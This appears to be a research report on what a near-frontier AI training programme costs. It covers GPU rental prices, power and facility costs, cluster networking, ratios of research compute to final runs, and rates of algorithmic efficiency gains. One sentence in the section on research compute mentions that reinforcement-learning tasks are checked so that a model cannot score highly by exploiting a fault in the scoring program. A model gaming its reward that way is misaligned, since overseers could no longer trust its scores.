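None of this shows that the share sell-off brought rents down. If anything, news about rents brought shares down in late November, when the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius lost 11% on the day that SemiAnalysis warned of a cooling rental market. H100 rents held up better than those of newer chips and rose in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). On 3 December TechCrunch reported that SemiAnalysis, Ornn and a third index provider, Silicon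 Data, all considered rents fairly stable. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, which relays that report, adds that the indexes rely mostly on neoclouds and so may miss what is happening at the hyperscalers.

### The price of thousands of connected chips

The one-year contract price is the best published guide to the cost of a large training run. On-demand prices usually apply to far fewer chips, and a spot provider can interrupt the run.

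A newcomer has to commit more money than even the contract price suggests. Most large neoclouds want customers to sign for at least a year, and SemiAnalysis's contract prices are based on customers paying a quarter of the total in advance. A run of 10,000 chips for 45 days, enough to train a model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size, costs about $25 million at $2.35 an hour. Renting the same chips for a year costs $206 million, with $51 million due at the start. A developer can use the remaining months for experiments or for serving customers, or sublet the chips, but it has to find the money first. At $1.70 an hour, the same contract would have cost $149 million.

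Rental prices may also have risen for large clusters while falling for small ones. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in late November that prices were falling for groups of up to about 5,000 chips and rising for some tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). He repeated this a week later in reply to SemiAnalysis's finding of a 10% fall (Investing.com, *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig*). SpaceX rents out such clusters, so Musk has an interest in high prices for them, and no public index separates prices by cluster size.

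His claim is still plausible, because a slow network wastes chip time. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* gives an example in which a customer gets a 10% discount but the job takes 20% more hours, so the bill rises by 8%. A discount on poorly connected chips may therefore not save a developer any money when training a large model.

SemiAnalysis's public history of contract prices stops in April 2026, but Neysa's renewals allow a rough estimate for the end of the year. Applying their 50% to 70% increase to the midpoint of the contract range in late 2025, about $1.73, gives a price between $2.60 and $2.90, close to the $3 that developers paid in 2023. Indian prices may differ from those elsewhere, and Neysa has an interest in making prices sound high. If the estimate is right, a run with a tenth of Grok 4's compute cost about $68 million in December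 2026, up from $42 million at the October 2025 low.

Prices could fall again in 2027. JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and SpaceX plans a large expansion. But most observers in 2025 also expected rental prices to keep falling, yet within six months almost no compute was left to rent, so a lasting collapse in compute prices remains hypothetical. Even after its price fell in November 2026, the B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier.

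## Power, buildings and networks: the costs that remain when chips become cheap

Even if compute prices collapsed, they would not fall to zero. An H100 also needs electricity, cooling, a building, a server, a network connecting it to other chips, and people to repair it. These costs set a floor on rental prices. The floor depends on which of them the owner has already paid.

### What an hour would cost if the chip were free

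The electricity for an hour of computing costs:

kilowatts per GPU × facility overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server draws another 575 watts per chip, and switches, storage and other equipment add about 10%, according to *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report. That makes 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. The data centre's total power use is higher than the power that reaches the computing equipment, mostly because of cooling and losses in power delivery. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) puts the ratio of the two at about 1.25 for the newest GPU cloud sites and 1.4 or more for most rented facilities. At a ratio of 1.3 and a price of $0.078 per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each GPU costs 1.4 × 1.3 × $0.078 ≈ $0.14 an hour.

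This assumes the chips run at full power. In its Grok 4 estimate, Epoch AI assumed an average draw of three-quarters of peak power and an overhead factor of 1.2, which would lower the cost to $0.10 an hour. It also allowed for electricity prices of up to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for an H100 running at full power would cost $0.36 an hour.

Data centre landlords charge a monthly rent for each kilowatt of capacity a tenant reserves. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2026) gives average rents at the end of 2025, excluding electricity. Tenants paid $201 per kilowatt for 250 kilowatts to 1 megawatt, $156 for 5 to 20 megawatts and $141 for more than 20 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 14 megawatts, so its rent is about $218 per chip per month, or $0.30 an hour.

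Electricity and rent together cost $0.44 per chip-hour. Patel and Nishball's 2023 figure for hosting an eight-chip server was lower, at $1,871 a month, or $0.32 per chip-hour. They warned that many of their inputs were unrepresentative, and rents have risen since.

Staff and repairs are harder to price. Ten engineers earning $330,000 a year, the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assume for research staff, would add $0.04 per chip-hour to the cost of a 10,000-chip cluster. Replacing parts worth 2% of the hardware's price each year would add $0.07. A reasonable guess for both together is therefore $0.10 per chip-hour.

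The chip also needs hardware around it. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, price an H100 server at about $190,000, or $250,000 with its share of the network, storage and other equipment. The larger figure comes to $31,250 per chip. Cottier and colleagues found that a complete server costs about 1.64 times as much as the chips inside it. By that ratio, the chip accounts for $14,500 of that $31,250 and everything else for $16,800. The ratio comes from three older Nvidia chips, so the split is rough.

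The last step spreads the hardware cost over five years and adds 10% interest on the average debt, about the rate a leading neocloud pays on unsecured debt, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). The table adds up the parts and compares each running total with the October 2025 low of $1.70. Its last column applies the running total to a training run that uses a tenth of Grok 4's compute and cost $42 million at that low.

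| Cost | Per H100-hour | Running total | Distance below $1.70 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.14 | $0.14 | 92% | $3 million |
| Repairs and operators | $0.10 | $0.24 | 86% | $6 million |
| Facility rent | $0.30 | $0.54 | 68% | $13 million |
| Other server parts, network, storage | $0.48 | $1.02 | 40% | $25 million |
| The chip | $0.41 | $1.43 | 16% | $35 million |

If H100s were free but a developer had to pay for everything else, an H100-hour would still cost about $1.02. Including the chips, the total is $1.43, close to the $1.42 that Patel and Nishball give as the cost in 2025 before any profit for the cloud company. The two totals use the same hardware price, so they are not fully independent.

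### How far rents can fall, and for how long

Once an owner has bought its servers and signed a lease on the building, it gains from renting out its chips at any price above the costs it would avoid by leaving them idle, which are at most about $0.24 an hour. When the lease comes up for renewal, the owner could also avoid the facility rent, so it needs $0.54 an hour to justify renewing.

Some chip owners would rent out their chips for even less. CBRE, a property company, reports that American data centres increasingly require tenants to pay for 60% to 85% of their reserved power whether they use it or not. A tenant with such a contract saves only 15% to 40% of its electricity bill by switching off its chips, or $0.02 to $0.06 per chip-hour.

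Rents could therefore fall by two-thirds or more from their 2025 low before owners had a reason to turn off their H100s. A fall to $0.54 from the estimated December 2026 price of $2.60 to $2.90 would be about 80%. Rents that low would require a severe glut, because owners cut prices only as far as they must to find customers. Bankruptcies wouldn't necessarily end the glut, since whoever bought the chips cheaply could profit at a low rent.

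Such prices couldn't last, because nobody would buy new chips. As old ones wore out or demand grew, rents would rise until new installations paid for themselves again. A newcomer that needs a cluster for only three months could still train its model before rents rose.

The long-run floor for H100 rents depends on what newer chips cost and how fast they are. Patel and Nishball estimate that an hour on a GB200, a Blackwell chip, costs about 1.6 times as much as an hour on an H100, or roughly $2.27. If the GB200 trains a model twice as fast, replacing an hour of H100 work costs $1.14. If it trains three times as fast, the cost is $0.76. H100 rents can therefore fall well below the cost of replacing an H100 with another H100, even without a glut.

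Rents for new chips could also fall a long way before neoclouds lost money on them. Nvidia has begun to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum income from their GPUs for six years, which makes banks more willing to lend to them. In Nishball and colleagues' example for the GB300, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 an hour, and a neocloud earning only that would have a return of zero or slightly below. The market price for a six-year contract was about $4.00 in July 2026, so rents could have dropped by about 40% before such a project stopped covering its costs. The guarantee may also slow a collapse in rents, since a neocloud that can sell to Nvidia at an agreed price has no reason to accept less.

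### Why old chips drop out first

Older chips use more electricity for the same computation. The A100, the H100's predecessor, draws up to 400 watts, but an H100 does about 3.15 times as many 16-bit operations per second. If the rest of the cluster's power use scales with the chip's, the A100s needed to replace one H100, with their share of the cluster's other equipment, draw 2.5 kilowatts instead of 1.4 and take up more of the building's capacity. Electricity and facility rent for these A100s cost $0.79 an hour, compared with $0.44 for the H100.

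If H100s rent for $0.60, the owner of an H100 can still pay for electricity and space, but someone who got A100s for free would lose money by renting space to run them. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the break-even points rise to $1.19 for the A100s and $0.66 for the H100. In a data centre with no spare power, an old chip also uses capacity that a newer one could use more profitably, so the owner has reason to remove it even sooner.

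Rents were far above these levels in 2026, when demand was strong enough to keep even six-year-old A100s running. If rents collapsed, however, part of the apparent surplus of cheap chips would be too expensive to run.

### Why scattered GPUs do not make a cluster

A large model doesn't fit on a single chip. Patel and Nishball calculate that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the size they give for GPT-4, can need 10.8 terabytes of memory during training. That would fill 135 H100s. Engineers therefore divide both the model and the data among many chips:

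- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work on every layer of the model. They exchange results constantly and need extremely fast links, so they usually sit in the same server.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and each passes its results on to the next.
- In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. The groups then combine their adjustments to the parameters. This requires the least communication, so engineers use it across the slowest links.

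Normally, all the groups have to combine their adjustments before any of them can start the next step, so one slow connection can hold up the whole cluster. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produces 3.2 terabytes of adjustments per step at two bytes per parameter. If 256 chips hold one copy of the model and each has a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, they can send all of this in roughly a quarter of a second. A single 100-gigabit-per-second line between two sites would take more than four minutes, and a 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take about seven hours. If a step takes two seconds to compute, chips linked by either of these slower connections would spend nearly all their time waiting.

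Cottier and colleagues estimate that a fast network makes up about a fifth of a cluster's hardware cost. The share is slightly higher for clusters of more than 4,096 GPUs, which need another layer of switches. Optical links that reach from 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as those limited to 50 metres, and longer ones can cost more than ten times as much. Developers save money by grouping chips into "islands", with full-speed connections within each island and slower ones between islands. In one Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, the network between islands was seven times slower than the network within them.

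With a good network, training slows only a little as a cluster grows. When Patel and Nishball (2024) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation fell from 38.1% on 64 H100s to 35.5% on 2,048. A badly configured network wastes far more. Their *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* reports that without two particular software packages, GPUs can send only 80 gigabits per second over a 400-gigabit connection.

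Large clusters also break down often. Patel and Nishball found that even a top operator has about one failure a week for every 512 H100s. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every nine hours, or about 125 during a 45-day run. Developers can save time by copying the lost state from other chips instead of restarting from a saved version of the model. In 2024 most leading laboratories did this, while many smaller firms still restarted from saved versions. A newcomer may therefore need more hours for the same run.

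Few suppliers may have a cluster large enough for a near-frontier training run. In October 2024 most neocloud clusters had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. A run with a tenth of Grok 4's compute would take 500 days on 2,048 H100s. Finishing in 90 days would require about 11,400 H100s in one fast network, which a developer can't assemble from the small lots that cloud companies advertise at the lowest prices. Some buyers already care more about the cluster than the hourly price. SMM, a Chinese price-reporting firm, describes a company seeking 128 H200s to train a 300-billion-parameter model, which specified the network cards and round-the-clock operation but gave no price.

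### Training across distant sites

If developers could train one model across several distant data centres, they would need less power at each site. Leading developers had a reason to try this by September 2024, when their largest clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs and they planned clusters of more than 300,000 for 2025. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that power, permits and construction times were bringing single-site training close to its limits.

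One method is for each site to train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. If the two sites in the example above exchanged adjustments every 500 steps instead of every step, they would have about 17 minutes for a transfer that takes four minutes. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

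Developers have had some success over shorter distances. By 2024 Google was linking groups of up to 8,960 of its own chips through ordinary data centre networks, and at least one other major company was similarly training across several separate groups of GPUs. But xAI trained Grok 4 at a single site in Memphis in 2025, and OpenAI reported only one site, in Texas, for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Both runs suggest that leading developers still considered a single enormous site worth its cost, though they don't show that long-distance training is impossible at this scale, since a company with a big enough site would probably use it anyway.

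Long-distance training would also help the leaders more than newcomers. Each site still needs a fast cluster big enough to hold and train a complete copy of the model. A company with five such clusters could combine them, but a company with only scattered servers would not benefit.

### Getting power and space

In 2023 Patel and Nishball considered capital the only real barrier to starting a GPU cloud, because hosting a GPU server cost only about a quarter as much per month as paying for the server itself. By 2026, a developer with the money might still have had nowhere to put its chips. The 11,400 H100s in the example need about 16 megawatts. According to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), Northern Virginia, the largest market, had only 10.8 of its nearly 4,500 megawatts available in mid-2026. Only four of the eight main North American markets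 had at least 16 megawatts available, and not necessarily in one building.

Companies can't count on getting space quickly in new buildings. Customers had already leased 80% of the capacity under construction in these markets, and most tenants signing contracts in 2026 were securing space for 2028, according to JLL's midyear survey, as reported in Building Design+Construction's *Data center demand likely to be strong through at least 2028*. In California, data center developers must queue for power several years in advance, according to *Supply and Power Constraints Drive Strong Data Center Rent Growth* (2026). Even an existing building can take more than six months to convert to the liquid cooling that the newest servers need. CBRE adds that landlords increasingly prefer tenants with strong credit, which puts a new AI company at a disadvantage.

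Money can shorten some of these delays. While training Grok 4, xAI powered its data centre mainly with mobile gas turbines. According to Analysys Mason (2026), operators of GPU clusters spend less on backup power than operators of traditional data centres, because they may lose only minutes of computing time in a power cut. Some policies raise the cost of power. In July 2026 Virginia introduced a tax of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, which would add about $0.02 to the cost of an H100-hour.

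CBRE and JLL earn money from leasing data centres, so they have some interest in describing the market as tight. Nishball and colleagues, however, report that data centre space was the main bottleneck in 2025 but became considerably easier to find by early 2026. They say chip production then became the limit, followed by financing. Both accounts could be right if new buildings opened quickly and tenants filled them just as fast. CBRE's figures suggest this happened, since supply in the main markets grew by a third in a year while vacancy stayed below 2%.

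When a developer rents a working cluster, the cloud company has already secured the power. For other newcomers, the benefit of cheaper chips depends on why prices fell. If an investment bust made chips cheap, companies would give up networked clusters in buildings that already had power, and facility rents would probably fall too. If chips became cheap because factories produced more than data centres could accommodate, power and space would become scarcer and facility rents would rise. A developer might then be able to afford thousands of chips but be unable to run them.

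## Experiments, data and staff: why a programme costs many times its final run

A developer with enough connected chips and the power to run them still has to pay for much more than the final training run. At $2 per chip-hour, a run at the near-frontier threshold costs about $49 million, excluding earlier experiments, data and staff.

### How much research compute goes into final runs

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their spending on research and development (R&D) when they went public. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the models each company released. They then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

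A company pays for compute months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with models released one quarter later. They converted each model's training FLOP into dollars with the usual cost formula and ran the calculation 50,000 times, drawing utilisation and hourly price at random from plausible ranges. The last two columns of the table are based on their figures.

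| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs | R&D compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |

Total R&D compute therefore cost roughly 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, the total R&D compute for DeepSeek-V3 cost $22 million to $56 million, compared with the widely reported $5.6 million for its final run.

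All three shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, or a multiplier between 4 and 16. That share is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo from the final runs but could not remove it from the R&D total. If Z.ai's estimate is about as uncertain, its share could also be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

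The spending totals may also be too low. Z.ai's covers only fees to outside compute providers, not its own hardware, so the final run's true share is probably lower. For MiniMax, Epoch AI elsewhere reports R&D compute of $142 million in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for twelve months. Unless the two figures cover different things, one of them is wrong. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax's multiplier is higher than 4.4.

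OpenAI's total comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research costs in 2024. If the period were three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion and the final-run share 8%.

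Most of OpenAI's final-run cost came from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million.

These are shares of spending. Final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP, because chips do less useful work during research, when they sit idle between experiments and while engineers find errors. If chips achieved half the utilisation during research that they do in a final run, Z.ai's final runs would account for 22% of its FLOP, compared with 12% of its spending. In FLOP, the multipliers for the three companies would fall to between 2.7 and 5.7, which is closer to the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used for earlier models. But a developer also pays for idle chips, so the spending ratio is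 what matters for its budget.

The ratios also cover a whole company over a year, including some research for models that came out much later. In a fast-growing company, this makes the multiplier look larger. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about 32% a quarter, so matching the models to spending one quarter earlier or later would change OpenAI's ratio noticeably. A developer that wanted to train only one model might manage with a lower multiplier.

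### Where the rest of the compute goes

Much of a programme's spending goes into tests at smaller scale. Developers try changes to the network's design or data mix on small models first, then on larger ones, because an improvement can shrink or grow with the size of the model. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, whose advantage over older designs increases with training compute. Testing at a realistic size is expensive, since twenty tests that each use 5% of the final run's compute together cost as much as that run. Developers also do rehearsals, called derisking runs, to find faults before they commit thousands of chips for months.

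Developers also use compute to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes. Some training runs use compute but fail, and some produce models that are not good enough to release. Preparing tasks for reinforcement learning takes compute too, because engineers have to run models on the tasks to check that a model can't get a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

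AI agents that carry out research are a newer expense. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026 and that safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures of AI development that the public should be able to see. If other laboratories published such figures, analysts would depend less on leaks and stock-exchange filings.

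### Whether followers can skip the experiments

A company near the frontier spends heavily on experiments because it doesn't know which ideas will work. A follower can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff or train on their models' outputs (distillation), so it might need far fewer experiments. If so, the multiplier of 10 applies to the leaders, and newcomers could enter for little more than the cost of a final run.

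On this view, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does spend a larger share, 22.6%, but it may have had unusual help, since Anthropic accuses it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and MiniMax's is too if its video models are excluded. With only three companies and such wide intervals, Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

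The figures rule out the strongest version of the argument, at least for these two companies. Besides their final runs, MiniMax spent about $109 million on R&D compute and Z.ai about $189 million. Knowing that a method works at another laboratory evidently did not spare them most of the testing. One likely reason is that a published method still has to work with the follower's own data, chips and software.

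However, the filings show what the two companies chose to spend, which may be well above what copying requires. Both sell their own models in a crowded market, so they have reason to look for improvements their rivals lack. A developer content to follow published methods could do less research, but the two companies' spending is not a good guide to how much that would cost.

### Salaries, data and experience

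Epoch AI has also broken down the total expenses of three developers, including the cost of serving users. The table shows the breakdown as percentages, calculated from Epoch AI's dollar figures. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could not separate staff from other costs.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
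| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| All compute | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The figures in Anthropic's column come from press reports, and the company's prospectus has since given a lower share for compute. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025, or 58%. The revenue, operating loss and compute bill in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) imply a share of about 53% for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public through a journalist, suggest a similar share. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic,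 Adding It Up*.

Staff are the largest identifiable cost after compute at Z.ai and MiniMax. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, according to Epoch AI. A team of 100 would cost $35 million a year at American rates, which is most of the price of a threshold run, or $10 million to $20 million at DeepSeek's. Cheaper chips don't lower these salaries, and might raise them if new developers start competing for the same few engineers.

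Data costs are harder to find, because Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't list them separately. Synthetic data gets cheaper as compute prices fall, because most of its cost is chip time. Licences for books and news archives don't get cheaper, and neither does the work of experts who write and check tasks for reinforcement learning. The leaders' budgets for these tasks, such as the $1 billion a year that Anthropic reportedly discussed, are larger than everything MiniMax and Z.ai spent in the periods above.

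Experience doesn't appear in a company's accounts, but a team without it needs more chip-hours for the same run and is more likely to discover a mistake only after weeks of training. The 4-to-10 multiplier comes from companies that had already trained several generations of models, so a developer's first attempt could have a higher one.

### How much of a price fall reaches the total

If compute makes up a share *s* of a programme's cost and its price falls by a fraction *x*, the developer can buy the same compute and save:

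reduction in programme cost = *s* × *x*

The expenses behind the table's shares include compute for serving users, which a newcomer barely needs at first. Excluding it, R&D compute is 51% of MiniMax's expenses and 60% of Z.ai's. Anthropic's share seems similar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of compute in the first half of 2026, and R&D World puts the company's total R&D expense at $9.74 billion, so the share is at least 61%. A value of *s* = 0.6 is therefore reasonable, though it would be nearer 0.75 for a developer that spent only on R&D compute and staff, in MiniMax's or Z.ai's proportions.

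With *s* = 0.6, a 50% fall in compute prices cuts the programme cost by 30%, and a 75% fall cuts it by 45%. Even free compute would cut it by only 60%. After prices have halved once, compute makes up 43% of the smaller total, so a second halving cuts that total by only 21%.

The next table applies this to a programme whose final run uses a tenth of Grok 4's compute. It assumes that R&D compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final run and makes up 60% of the programme cost when compute is priced at $2 an hour.

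| Price per H100-hour | Final run | All R&D compute | Staff, data and other costs | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $49 million | $197–492 million | $131–328 million | $328–820 million |
| $1.00 | $25 million | $98–246 million | $131–328 million | $230–574 million |
| $0.50 | $12 million | $49–123 million | $131–328 million | $180–451 million |

Even at $0.50 an hour, the cheapest of these programmes costs more than three times as much as the final run does at $2. The $0.50 price would also be unlikely to last, because it is slightly below the $0.54 an owner needs to justify renewing the lease on its building. The programme totals are rough but of the same order as what MiniMax spent in nine months and Z.ai in six.

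The formula also applies to price rises. If the one-year H100 price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to about $2.75 in December 2026, as Neysa's renewals suggest, a programme with *s* = 0.6 became 37% more expensive.

Long contracts can delay these effects. Tom's Hardware reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic had committed to at least $265.6 billion of future purchases, and that it can't cancel most of its largest deals.

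A follower that skips experiments has a cheaper programme but gains less from falling compute prices. If a programme spends $300 million on compute and $200 million on other costs, halving the compute price saves it $150 million, or 30%. A developer that had learned enough from others to need only $100 million of compute, with the same staff and data, would spend $300 million in total, and the same price cut would save it $50 million, or 17%.

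## Algorithmic efficiency: how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The number of chip-hours needed to reach a given capability falls every year, because better network designs, training methods and data raise algorithmic efficiency. The programme costs above hold that number fixed. If efficiency triples in a year, a capability that takes 30 million chip-hours today will take 10 million a year from now, and the training run will cost two-thirds less even if chip rents stay the same.

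Published estimates of the gain run from less than twofold to 60-fold a year.

### Two ways to measure the gain

One approach uses a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's performance to its training compute. Researchers fit the equation to models of many sizes from many years. If newer models do better than their compute would predict, the researchers credit the difference to better methods and data.

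The other approach is to pick a benchmark score and track over time the smallest amount of training compute any model has used to reach it. For example, GPT-4 took 6.4 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.9-fold a year, and the true gain was larger because DeepSeek-V3 is the stronger model.

Both approaches usually rely on outside estimates of how much compute each model took.

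### From 3× to 60× a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, which test how well a model predicts the next word. It estimates that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

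The true uncertainty is wider. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× after a data update. It also accepts a serious objection from another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that the statistical model wrongly assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. This error could make the estimate much too high or too low.

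Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With their central values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

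To measure *k*, which describes how much extra compute improves a model, Ho, Denain and colleagues needed families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods at different sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta and with four models each. The first Llama family implies an efficiency gain of 5× a year, Llama 2 implies 4×, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1× to 50×. Llama 3.1 gives a high figure because its low *k* means extra compute helped little, so better methods must explain most of the improvement. The researchers distrust that result but found no good reason to exclude it.

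The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on AI risk. The paper applies the second approach to models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability with an index of ten benchmarks. The median gain across score levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

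The detailed results in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* show how unstable this approach is. Gains at individual score levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a great deal of compute for its score, not because of a breakthrough that week. Even so, leaving out Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowered the average only to 44× and did not change the median.

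MIRI's figure is also higher because it measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute. Followers know the capability is possible and can use distillation, whereas Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their estimate.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on benchmarks than the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so a higher cost of serving users offsets part of the saving in training. Newer models may also do well partly because developers tuned them to the benchmarks. One critic who raised both points still expected the compute needed for a high score to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, but cautioned that this would overstate real progress.

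### The estimates of 2026

Studies published in 2026 did not settle how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models and separated progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by a factor of 7.5. That is about 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

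The lowest estimate, that efficiency rose 1.57× a year (interval 1.49× to 1.65×), comes from an experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Because they trained the models themselves, they did not have to estimate other developers' compute. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they tested only public methods on fairly easy questions, without reinforcement learning.

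An Epoch AI opinion piece estimates that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Its author stresses that this is a guess. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still found that existing estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

The relevant rate for a newcomer trying to match a year-old model is the rate of catch-up, which is probably higher than 3× a year if the newcomer can learn from stronger models. MIRI's 60× is a poor basis for a budget because it depends on a few extreme cases and excludes the cost of running the model. Rates of 3× and 6× are reasonable, fairly cautious assumptions.

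### Better data as a source of efficiency

Much of the efficiency gain seems to come from data. In Dwarkesh Patel and Han's experiment, better datasets improved efficiency 12-fold over six years, while better model recipes improved it only 3.7-fold. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) contrasts Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, whose training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 performs much better on the tasks people measure, though Llama 2 probably retains more information from obscure forum posts.

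Some efficiency gains come from better data, which developers have to pay for. When a larger model writes the training data for a smaller one, analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so the measured gain is larger than the true saving.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements, like the Transformer, save a larger share of compute as training runs get bigger, while others save the same share at any size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which kind produced the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023.

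Gundlach and colleagues first removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The tested improvements included the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time. All of them together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

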